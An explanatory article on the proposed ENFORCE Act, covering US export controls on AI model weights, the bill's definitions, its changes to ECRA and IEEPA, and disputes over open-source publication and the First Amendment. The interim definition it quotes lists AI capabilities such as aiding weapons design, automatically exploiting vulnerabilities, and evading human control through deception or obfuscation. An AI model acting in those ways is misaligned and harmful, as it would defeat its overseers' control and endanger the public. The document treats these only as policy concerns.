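# The ENFORCE Act and US export controls on AI model weights

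## Why did members of Congress want export controls on AI models?

The ENFORCE Act was a bill in the US House of Representatives that would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to require Americans to get a licence before exporting certain AI systems, including their weights, the learned numbers that make them work. Two Republicans, Michael McCaul of Texas and John Moolenaar of Michigan, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Susan Wild of Pennsylvania, introduced it on 8 May 2024. It never became law, and AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

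The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) is short. It has five sections, and the operative ones all amend existing statutes. (McCaul's committee dropped "Restriction of" from the name in its press releases.) The bill is therefore hard to understand without some knowledge of the system it would have changed.

### Export controls and model weights

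An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go to foreign places or persons. The controls at issue here cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. It draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which restored the president's authority to control dual-use exports without relying on emergency powers (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Under that authority, BIS issues detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of dual-use technologies with a classification number for each entry.

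A company that wants to sell a product abroad must first determine whether the product is subject to the EAR, which can cover physical goods, software and technology, according to *Determine what is subject to the EAR* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company then finds the product's classification. According to BIS, whether the product needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and what for, so a company may need a licence to sell a processor to one buyer but not to another. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EAR also list parties for whom BIS will presumptively refuse licence applications.

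When a company needs a licence, BIS often consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before deciding. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis from 2024, describes rounds of requests and referrals that can delay approval. Export law also covers some sharing within the United States. If a university shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign student there, the law treats that as a "deemed export", and the university may need a licence.

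Model weights are an unusual thing to put under export controls. They are the enormous set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until an AI model produces useful outputs, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supported the bill, described them as "a giant list of numbers" in its blog post *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024). The post also points out that weights are awkward to control because the most advanced systems would soon cost billions of dollars to produce but essentially nothing to move across a border.

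The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama series, posts the weights for anyone to download, sometimes under a licence that limits use. News coverage and politicians usually call these models "open source". A government can at least ask a company to apply for permission before it sells a closed model's weights to a named foreign buyer, but there is no buyer to check once a developer has posted weights publicly.

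### The gap the sponsors described

By 2024 BIS already had tight controls on AI hardware. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and limited how Americans could help China obtain them. *The ENFORCE Act* (Johnson, Galan and colleagues, 2024), a note for clients of the law firm Snell & Wilmer, treats those rules as the model for the bill.

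The bill's sponsors complained that existing controls covered only hardware. In its summary of the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which McCaul chaired, wrote that BIS could block exports of the most advanced chips but had no "clear legal authority" over transfers of the AI systems that companies build with them. The committee said an American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. It added that American researchers could work in Chinese laboratories on AI capable of helping with bioweapons or hacking American infrastructure, and BIS would have "no way" to respond. To address this second problem, the bill relied on the legal category of a "US person", which covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and companies organised under US law, and lets the government regulate what they do even abroad.

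The EAR already cover software and technology, and the committee's summary gives no legal argument for why the authority to control AI models would be unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation offered one, arguing that the function of traditional software lies in its code, while the weights of a neural network capture its function entirely. On this account, it is unclear whether rules written with programs and blueprints in mind cover a list of numbers that no programmer wrote.

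Supporters also differed in how strongly they claimed that existing authority fell short. Johnson and colleagues wrote that BIS "arguably" lacked the authority, and McCaul said it lacked clear authority. Krishnamoorthi went further, saying that under current law the national security community "does not have the authority necessary" to keep dangerous AI systems from the Chinese Communist Party. The difference matters because an agency with unclear authority can issue a rule and defend it in court, while an agency with no authority cannot lawfully issue one. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024) is consistent with the weaker claim, since it describes the bill as intended to "bulletproof" future AI export rules against legal challenge. Commerce eventually imposed controls on two AI models in June 2026 without the bill.

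The Biden administration was also considering export controls on AI models. Reuters reported on the day the sponsors introduced the bill that Commerce was weighing limits on the export of closed models, which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could then sell to almost anyone in the world without government oversight. Three people familiar with the discussions said officials might borrow a threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report their plans and test results to Commerce once the computing power used in training passed a set level. A control using that threshold would probably have covered only future models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, knew of no released model that had reached it, though Google's Gemini Ultra seemed close.

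The department was far from a proposal. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that models were an obvious potential choke point, but that it "remains to be seen" whether the government could control them in practice. A source who had talked to people in Congress, the administration and the companies told Axios that many of them were "struggling to get their heads around" the right balance. Still, administration officials helped draft the bill, according to Reuters. It therefore looks like members of both parties were willing to provide legal cover for rules the administration was already considering.

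### What was China actually getting?

The committee's central example, a top American company selling its best model to China, was hypothetical. Neither McCaul nor the committee named a company that had done it. OpenAI had not officially released ChatGPT in mainland China, according to *US Plans to Limit American-made AI Models in China*, VOA Learning English's adaptation of a Reuters story. Chinese engineers still accessed it through virtual private networks that hid their locations, and many companies built products on OpenAI's models. In December 2023, OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, after the news site The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AI.

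Supporters of the bill cited ByteDance as a warning, and the case does show that Chinese firms wanted American models. But ByteDance used OpenAI's models through an account and did not obtain the weights. OpenAI cut off its access without any order from BIS. A licence requirement on the transfer of weights would not obviously have changed what happened. The episode is better evidence for a different worry, that access to closed models depended on each company's own policy, which the company could change at any time.

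Chinese reliance on open-weight models was much easier to show. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research laboratory, told China's premier, Li Qiang, that most Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama and that the country "severely lacks autonomy" in the field. Later that year Reuters reported that research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool for military intelligence work, a case the American Action Forum cites as evidence of a gap in the controls. This sits awkwardly with the sponsors' case. McCaul told his colleagues that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source models, which means that on his own reading it would have left alone the American AI that Chinese developers were demonstrably using. (Reuters read the bill the other way, as clearing obstacles to the control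 of open models, and critics did too.)

### The national-security case

The four sponsors gave overlapping reasons in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*. McCaul said the government had the tools to keep critical hardware from adversaries' militaries and needed the same for software. Moolenaar, who chaired the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wanted to keep American innovations out of adversaries' hands. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on that committee, warned that AI might enable a future cyberattack on the United States. Wild stressed that the executive branch could choose whether to use the power.

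McCaul argued the case at more length on 22 May 2024, at the markup, where the committee debated the bill and voted on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published his remarks in *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). He compared AI with the Manhattan Project and said AI would decide whether America remained the leading superpower or China eclipsed it. He praised BIS for revoking licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei, and he wanted it to be able to do the same with what he called "military-grade AI systems".

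The only evidence McCaul offered about Chinese conduct came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It had reported the year before that China was using commercial AI advances to prepare its military for a war over Taiwan. If the commission was right, that is good evidence of intent. But McCaul did not say whose commercial AI the Chinese military was using, and if it came from Chinese companies, no American licence requirement would apply to it.

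Much of the case for controls was a forecast. The committee said in its background notes that the bill would safeguard "future AI systems" and give BIS no authority over existing ones. The bill's text contains no such exclusion, and it defines the systems it covers by what they can do, regardless of when they were built. Krishnamoorthi spoke of a future attack. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in August that the most capable systems were "fast approaching" the point where they could serve as cyber weapons or as platforms for designing deadly biological agents. It compared the proposed controls with the effort to keep military technology from the Soviet Union.

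The clearest argument for acting early appeared in an open letter to congressional leaders on 18 September 2024, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024). Two of the foundation's staff signed it, along with people from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Progress, the Bull Moose Project and the National Security Institute. They conceded that the American models Chinese firms had used so far "may not yet pose a national security or economic threat". But they expected that "in the coming years" models would be able to help design bioweapons or give an attacker a significant advantage in cyber operations, and they argued that Congress should have the authority in place before then. This reasoning is sensible because a statute takes time to pass and nobody can recall weights that have already left the country, but the strength of the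 case in 2024 depended on how far one trusted the forecast.

The signatories also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a companion measure that the House had passed the week before. They believed the chip controls were working and wanted the two bills to close ways around them. A Chinese firm that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them through a foreign cloud provider, and the signatories pointed to rapidly growing chip imports in countries such as Singapore. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to address this. The firm could also skip training and license a finished American model, which the signatories wanted the ENFORCE Act to prevent. On this view, licensing a model is a way to buy the results of computation, so chip controls are less useful if models are uncontrolled.

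The signatories also argued that controls would help American industry. They wrote that the United States leads in satellites and advanced chips, which are both under fairly strict export control. Makers of solar panels and electric vehicles, they said, sold their technology to China with few restrictions, and Chinese firms took or copied it. Four industries are a small sample. Governments also tend to control technologies in which they already lead, so some of the correlation would appear even if controls had no effect on the industry or harmed it slightly. The signatories mention another cause of the losses, Chinese subsidies that let firms sell below cost.

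### The 64 percent poll

At the markup, McCaul also claimed public support, saying that "a recent industry poll" had found that 64 percent of respondents, Democrats and Republicans alike, supported the key provisions of the ENFORCE Act. He did not say who ran the poll, when it took place, how many people took part, or what the question was. "Industry poll" could mean a poll of people who work in the technology industry or one that an industry group paid for, and the mention of party suggests that the respondents were ordinary voters. Without the question's wording, readers cannot tell which provisions respondents thought they were supporting, so the figure is very weak evidence of public support.

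Other polling at least makes the number plausible. Time reported that 63 percent of respondents favoured making it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries in a late June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates caution in AI development. That survey took place a month after McCaul spoke, so it cannot be his source. The institute published the wording of a similar question in polling results dated January 2025 (AI Policy Institute, 2025). The pollsters asked about a bill to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. They gave respondents one argument for the bill, that China and terrorists could misuse the models, and one against, that controls would burden small companies and be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI.

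That question is fairly balanced, but it describes a ban. The ENFORCE Act would have let officials decide later which systems needed a licence, and would not have made any export illegal on the day it passed. A voter could easily like the idea of a ban but distrust giving officials that power, or the reverse.

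## What would the bill have allowed the government to do?

The ENFORCE Act would have defined a class of risky AI systems and given the president power to require licences for exporting them and for helping others build or use them. In practice, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have exercised that power, because presidents delegate most of their authority under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to the department.

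### Which AI systems?

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in May 2024 begins by defining an "artificial intelligence system" very broadly, as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights and any other numerical parameters associated with it. Naming weights addresses the worry that rules for programs and blueprints might not cover them.

It is debatable how much legal doubt the bill would have removed. BIS could already control software and technology, and the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines technology as including information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Weights are information, and nobody can use a model without them. A lawyer could argue that weights are the model itself rather than information about how to use it, but that would make them look a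 lot like software. Weights probably fall into at least one of the two categories, though naming them in the law would have been a simple way to settle the question.

The weights of a spam filter are also an "artificial intelligence system" under this wording, so the narrower term, "covered artificial intelligence system", matters more. The bill gave an interim definition of that term, which would have applied until Commerce wrote its own. It covered systems that perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to American national security and foreign policy. The text gives three examples: making it substantially easier to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. Because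 "such as" introduces the list, officials could have added other capabilities of similar seriousness.

The bill could have covered a system that did not yet have any of these capabilities, even if its developer had tested it thoroughly and found nothing dangerous. A system would have qualified if someone "could foreseeably" modify it to have them, and the text puts no limit on the cost or difficulty of the modification. It would also have qualified if officials could reasonably expect the capabilities to appear, for instance because the system resembled another model in which they had emerged unexpectedly.

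Safeguards would not have exempted a model either. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents would still have been covered if it had the underlying ability to answer them. That is reasonable when a developer transfers the weights, since the buyer can retrain the model to remove the refusals. It is less obviously reasonable when the developer keeps the weights and sells only access, because the developer still controls the safeguards.

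Most of this wording closely follows the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. The drafters made several changes, nearly all of which widened the definition.

| | Executive Order 14110 | ENFORCE Act, interim definition |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters | No minimum |
| Type of model | Trained on broad data and useful in many contexts | Any AI system |
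| Modification | "Could be easily modified" | "Could foreseeably be modified" |
| Help with weapons | For non-experts | For experts or non-experts |
| Resemblance to another dangerous model | Not mentioned | Can be enough |
| Safeguards | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The missing size criterion is probably the most important change. A small, specialised model for designing toxins would fall outside the order's definition and inside the bill's. That is a point in the bill's favour, since size is a crude measure of danger. But a developer can count parameters before it starts training, whereas it cannot easily determine whether officials will think a future modification foreseeable. (The computing-power threshold that Commerce was considering for its own rule came from a different part of the order, and the bill does not contain that either.)

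The interim definition does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. In markup remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul gave an assurance that the controls were for closed systems. He was describing how he expected BIS to use the power, as the introduced text contained no such limit.

### The final definition

The bill would have required Commerce only to replace the interim definition with a regulation within 365 days, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and then to update it as necessary.

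The bill set few limits on how Commerce could write the regulation. Commerce had to consider "technical and non-technical factors", including those that would most effectively promote national security, but its final definition did not have to keep the three examples, or even the condition that a system pose a serious risk. Commerce could have chosen a narrow test based on computing power and results in dangerous-capability evaluations, or a definition much broader than the interim one.

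ECRA's general policy, which directs the government to use export controls only to the extent necessary and only after fully considering their economic impact, would still have applied. But ECRA also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally requires agencies to invite public comment on rules and lets people challenge them in court. It is unclear whether this exemption would have covered the final definition, because the bill put the duty to write that definition in ECRA's opening definitions, and the exemption refers to a different part of the statute. The bill itself did not require public comment.

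### Controls on people and controls on exports

ECRA already contains controls on US persons, but only for nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. Congress later expanded the last category to include other military and security services. An American engineer who helps a foreign government build a missile may need a licence even if no American part or document crosses a border.

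Section 3 of the bill would have added covered AI systems to these subjects. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said BIS could, for example, use the power to require leading American AI laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. For this purpose, US persons include anyone physically in the United States, so a Chinese citizen working at a laboratory in California would count.

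Section 4 would have let the president require US persons to obtain licences to export a covered system, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user within a foreign country. It would also have let the president require them to obtain licences for activities that "may support" the design, development, production, use, operation or maintenance of such a system, and for services relating to it.

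The licence requirement could have extended to "items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". Export controls normally apply to items, and BIS has jurisdiction over an item if it is in the United States, came from there, or has some other link to American technology. A model that a company in Shanghai trained on its own code might have no such link, in which case BIS could not require a licence for it. Under the bill, BIS could have required an American who worked on the model to get a licence. Published software also generally falls outside the EAR, which is one reason critics thought the phrase might let BIS control the posting of open weights.

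Section 4 copies the phrase, and nearly all of the list of supporting activities, from ECRA's existing controls on weapons, so Congress had already accepted this form of power. But while most people can tell whether they are working on a missile, a software engineer would find it much harder to tell whether a model could foreseeably be modified to enable cyberattacks.

ECRA provides that the president "shall" require licences for the listed weapons, and the bill changed that word to "may" for AI. Under ECRA, Commerce must also refuse an application if the activity would make a material contribution to one of those weapons. That rule refers to the existing list by paragraph number, and the bill put AI systems in a new paragraph. The rule therefore would not have covered AI, and BIS could have approved an application to help a foreign company with a covered model. Another provision lets Commerce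 notify a particular person that an activity needs a licence. It refers to the whole subsection and would have covered AI, so BIS could have started with a letter to one company instead of a public rule.

The committee emphasised that the bill would have let BIS impose controls "without requiring BIS to do so", and presented this discretion as protection for American innovation. BIS could have used it to write narrow controls, but a later administration could also have used it to write broad ones without going back to Congress. The law firm Baker Botts described the bill as aimed primarily at the threat from the Chinese military, but the operative text names no country, so BIS could have required licences for exports to Britain or Japan.

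Both powers also covered "emerging and foundational technologies" other than AI, if the government had identified them as essential to national security under section 1758 of ECRA. In that section's process, several departments consider what foreign countries are developing and how controls might affect American research, and the public can comment. Section 4 of the bill lists covered AI systems separately from these technologies, so BIS would apparently not have had to put an AI system through that process before requiring a licence.

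### The one-sentence change to emergency law

The last section would have amended a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents use to impose sanctions. IEEPA exempts informational materials. The original 1988 exemption covered imports and exports of things like publications, films and photographs. According to the U.S. Code, Congress replaced it in 1994 with a broader version that protects "any information or informational materials" regardless of format or medium of transmission. Its examples, which are not exhaustive, now include CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

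The exemption limits export controls as well as sanctions, because section 1754(b) of ECRA bars Commerce from using ECRA to control any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect. Whether model weights count as information or informational materials is an open question. If they do, a developer could argue that BIS has no power to require a licence for them.

The bill would have rewritten one of the exceptions to the exemption. Under existing law, the exemption does not protect exports that the government otherwise controls under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which dealt with national security. It also does not protect exports controlled under section 6, which dealt with foreign policy, but only where those controls promote non-proliferation or counter-terrorism. Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act when it passed ECRA, but the U.S. Code still contained the references to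 those sections in August 2025.

The bill would have replaced the old references, which point to repealed law, with a reference to section 1754 of ECRA. This would have updated the law, as the committee said, but also broadened it. Section 1754 contains most of BIS's licensing powers and would also have contained the bill's new power over AI systems. The bill would also have removed the condition about non-proliferation and counter-terrorism, so a control that BIS imposed for some other reason, such as human rights, would have qualified too.

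The result would have been circular, because BIS could not use section 1754 to control protected information, but information would lose its protection once BIS controlled it under section 1754. A court could have avoided this problem by holding that a control must be lawful on some other ground before the exception applies. The government would have had a strong argument that this reading leaves the amendment with very little effect. So the amendment would probably have deprived developers of the informational-materials argument once BIS decided to control their weights. It would not have affected First Amendment arguments, because Congress cannot change the Constitution by amending IEEPA.

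### The June 2024 version

In June, McCaul offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The law firm Akin notes the filing in its summary, *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions*. Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024) described a bipartisan amendment that would clarify BIS's authority to restrict exports of AI software to foreign adversaries, especially China.

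Several of the revisions addressed the complaint that the first text gave officials too much freedom. The new version would have required Commerce to consult more widely. It limited the controls to serious risks, a condition the introduced text had applied only in its interim definition. It also added five-year sunsets, so provisions would expire unless Congress renewed them, and called for a report on the Chinese military.

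The June version dropped the section on IEEPA but still addressed the informational-materials exemption, by rewriting an exception in section 1758(b)(4)(A) of ECRA. Under that provision as it appears in the U.S. Code, Commerce may not use section 1758 to control the export of a technology if IEEPA's list of exemptions describes the technology, or if some other law prohibits the government from regulating its export. The June version removed the first limit and kept the second.

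This would have removed the express protection for informational materials from section 1758, which Commerce itself later used. The change was narrower than the one in May because it left IEEPA alone and affected only one of ECRA's ways of imposing controls. It may also have achieved less than its drafters wanted. Section 1754(b) bars the use of ECRA against anything that IEEPA protects, and while that provision stood, a developer could have argued that it was one of the other laws that prohibit regulation. The government would have replied that Congress must have deleted the protection in section 1758 for a reason.

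It is unclear how much of the June version came from the Foreign Affairs Committee. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), a legislative tracking page, records that the committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 May, but it lists only the introduced text. McCaul may have offered the committee's text in June or revised it again, so the comparison above is with the introduced bill and does not show what the committee changed.

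### Weights, access and an engineer

Suppose an American developer sells a Chinese cloud company a copy of the weights of a closed model that meets the interim definition. This is an export in the ordinary sense, because the developer sends the weights out of the country. In 2024 BIS had no control aimed specifically at model weights, and the House committee believed that the developer could sell them without a licence.

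Under the existing rules, a developer selling a model to a foreign cloud company could have needed a licence if the company was on one of the government's lists of restricted parties, or if the developer knew that the company wanted the model for a prohibited weapons programme. The developer probably did not need a licence to sell to an ordinary commercial buyer. The bill would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for the sale whoever the buyer was.

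Now suppose the developer keeps the weights on its own servers in Virginia and sells the Chinese company an account. The company sends questions and receives answers but never gets the weights. ECRA defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Providing answers does not obviously transfer the model in either way, so in 2024 the developer would generally not have needed a licence for the access itself.

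The bill's power over exports would have had the same difficulty. Its power over supporting activities fits better, because selling an account plausibly supports the "use" of a covered system or is a service relating to one. BIS could probably have defended a licence requirement on that basis, but the text never mentions remote access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Announces HFAC Markup on Various Measures* (2024) lists another bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152), to amend ECRA to control "remote access of items". A company challenging BIS could have cited that bill as a sign that Congress dealt with remote access expressly when it wanted to. The argument has limited force, since that bill's supporters were mainly concerned with rented chips.

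Finally, the developer sends an American engineer to China to help the company install the model and adapt it for its customers. If she brings controlled technical documents or software, existing export rules apply to them. If she brings only her general skills, the law as it stood in 2024 mostly did not restrict her work, unless it supported one of the weapons on ECRA's list, helped a foreign military or intelligence service, or fell under another specific restriction, such as the 2022 rules on advanced chips.

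The bill would have made the clearest difference in this case. BIS could have required the engineer to get a licence for the work itself, even if the Chinese company had built the model without any American technology. If she were an Indian citizen on an American work visa, she would cease to be a US person after leaving for China, but her American employer would remain one, and BIS could have required the employer to get a licence before providing her services.

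## What did critics object to, and how did supporters answer?

The bill's civil-liberties critics worried most about developers who post weights online, who have no named buyer to check. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 May 2024, the day before the markup. They asked the committee to protect open publication, either in the bill or in its accompanying report. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had written five days earlier to ask the committee not to advance the bill.

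### Would posting a model count as exporting it?

The four groups argued that anything on the public internet is available abroad, so publishing parts of a model would be an export, and that Commerce could "effectively ban" publication by requiring a licence for it. They were mainly worried because outsiders use published models to check for discrimination. Some of the groups had already made this argument to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of Commerce studying open-weight models. They also noted that AI researchers had built on freely available work such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and PyTorch, a programming framework.

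The existing Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not cover software that its developer has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A model that anyone can download, copy and pass on should qualify for this exclusion. But some developers release weights only for research, or forbid harmful uses, and the groups feared that those models would not qualify.

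Whether they were right depends on the condition. A developer who makes researchers apply for access and forbids them to share the weights has plainly restricted dissemination. If a licence lets anyone share the weights but forbids using them to make weapons, the developer could argue that the licence restricts only use. The government could answer that recipients are not free to disseminate the weights if they must pass them on under the same terms. The groups also mentioned models that outsiders can reach only through an API, a connection for sending queries to the developer's servers. The exclusion fits those models poorly because the developer has not published them.

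Supporters replied that the law already protected open source. McCaul gave his assurance about open-source models at the markup, and the Foundation for American Innovation and its co-signatories called the worry "unfounded" in their September letter. They wrote that BIS already exempted open-source technology and did not consider public dissemination an export. They added that nobody would specialise open-source systems for purposes like designing bioweapons. That last point is weak, since anyone who downloads a general-purpose model can specialise it.

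The rest of the reply fairly described the rules in 2024, but it barely covered what BIS could have done under the bill. The exclusion is a regulation, which BIS can amend. The text the U.S. House published would also have let BIS require licences for items "not subject to control", which plausibly includes published software. The government had used export law in a similar way in the 1990s, when it required people to get permission before they published encryption software.

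In its letter, the coalition also praised a distinction between "publicly available and certain licensed advanced open-source models" but did not explain it. The wording reads as though BIS might treat some open models differently because of their licences, which is close to what the civil-liberties groups feared.

McCaul was right about how BIS would first use its power. In its first attempt at a rule, in January 2025, the agency wrote a licence requirement for the weights of some advanced models and exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. But the exemption relied on the same definition of "published", so it did not settle the status of models with use limits. A later administration could also have dropped the exemption.

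The groups proposed a modest fix. They wanted Congress to instruct BIS to make sure that the exclusion covered "open" AI systems, even as the meaning of openness changed. The instruction would have bound the agency only if it was in the statute, since a committee report would only have offered guidance. The introduced text, which predates the letter, has no such instruction. None of the known changes in the June version added one, and that version weakened the neighbouring protection for informational materials. It is unclear whether the committee added an instruction to the amended text it approved on 22 May.

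### Are model weights speech?

The ACLU and its co-signatories also thought the bill might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They cited *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, so the case does not settle whether model weights are protected too. The groups acknowledged a "robust debate" about that, but argued that the bill covered the entire model, including any source code.

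The main argument against First Amendment protection for model weights appeared a month before the ENFORCE Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had led a comment warning that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, responded in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He thinks people have misread the encryption cases.

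The first of those cases concerned Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though later courts, including the one in *Junger*, took a similar view of source code.

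Rozenshtein argues that code can be speech when people use it to communicate with each other, but that the claim weakens the more the code serves to instruct a machine. He puts weights close to object code, because even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of weights and say what they mean, whereas a programmer can read a short Python program and see what it does. He also borrows an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that handing someone a padlock is the best way to teach them how it works, but that this does not make the padlock speech. If it did, nearly everything would be speech.

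One objection is that scientific data are also unreadable in raw form, yet publishing them seems to be speech. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, whereas data describe something. I find this answer less decisive than the padlock argument, because researchers also study weights to learn how models work.

Rozenshtein also grants that there could be exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. Someone might also post weights as a protest against AI regulation, though he thinks the government could still win that case if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

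Other legal writers disagree about how strong the claim is. One article in Lawfare, the legal publication that also ran Rozenshtein's piece, argues that language models are made from expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. Another Lawfare article replies that a chatbot's outputs are not really communications from one human to another, since a model can describe the mating habits of a beetle its engineers know nothing about. It still accepts that some laws on AI systems could raise First Amendment problems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the litigation risks of licensing AI, concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

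Even a developer who persuaded a court that weights are speech could lose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for decoding DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A control on selling weights to a named Chinese company would probably survive on similar reasoning. A licence requirement for posting weights online is harder to defend, because it would also keep the weights from Americans, who are not the target of export controls.

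Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections built in, whether or not weights are speech, which he considers unclear. The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to block a film, and bear the burden of proof. The ENFORCE Act contained no such safeguards, and ECRA exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review. Adding safeguards would have slowed the government somewhat, but it would have made a licence requirement for publication much easier to defend.

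### Was the danger speculative?

The civil-liberties groups also objected that the harms listed in the bill's definition of a covered system were only examples. They contrasted this open-ended wording with the controls on "technical data" about munitions, which courts have upheld. Those controls cover information required to design, produce or operate a weapon. A general-purpose AI model might help with a weapon and with many other things, so a definition based on its capabilities will always cover more than weapons-related uses. Alondra Nelson, a former White House official who helped shape Biden's AI policy, similarly told Axios that it would become "increasingly difficult" to separate national-security uses from others.

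Supporters answered that BIS would consider threats case by case and control only the most advanced models. Officials may well have done so, but the bill did not require it. The June version's limit to serious risks would have helped somewhat.

The groups also wrote that, to their knowledge, there was no evidence beyond "speculative supposition" that AI appreciably increased the risk of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control. They wanted the government to compare AI with what people could already do without it, for example with a search engine. "Speculative supposition" comes from a partial dissent by Justice David Souter, so it is not a rule the Supreme Court has adopted. Still, the groups' claim was a reasonable description of the public evidence in May 2024. In September 2024, the bill's supporters conceded that the models Chinese firms had used might not yet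 pose a threat.

The objection that the biological risk was speculative is now much weaker. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. This expertise doesn't directly measure how much easier a model makes it to build a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, but it is much stronger evidence than supposition.

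The evidence on hacking is stronger. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because it was good at finding security vulnerabilities and they could use it to fix their own. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, was suspicious of the marketing but heard from people in the industry that the tool was good and useful, if "not magical". Finding vulnerabilities automatically is half of the bill's second example. The sponsors had to rely on a forecast, but someone drafting the bill today could point to actual models.

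This evidence does not answer the complaint about breadth or show that export licences would reduce the danger. Bloomfield and his co-authors argue that existing export rules, which the government wrote to prevent the spread of bioweapons, may be increasing the risk of such weapons.

### Would a licence requirement have worked?

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents nearly 400 companies and other organisations. In *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), it accepted that the bill permitted controls but did not require them. It still had "grave concerns" about authorising a licensing regime at that time. It expected licences to delay American releases and give an opening to foreign firms with weaker safety practices. As a result, it expected other governments to favour their own companies and the United States to lose influence over international AI rules.

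The Foundation for American Innovation replied to such criticism that the bill did not "impose any new controls or restrictions" and merely confirmed BIS's authority. That is true, but companies would reasonably have cared how BIS was going to use that authority, and SIIA's prediction depended on this too. American releases would have slowed if BIS had required a licence for every foreign customer of every advanced model, but hardly at all if it had required one only for selling a handful of dangerous models to the Chinese military.

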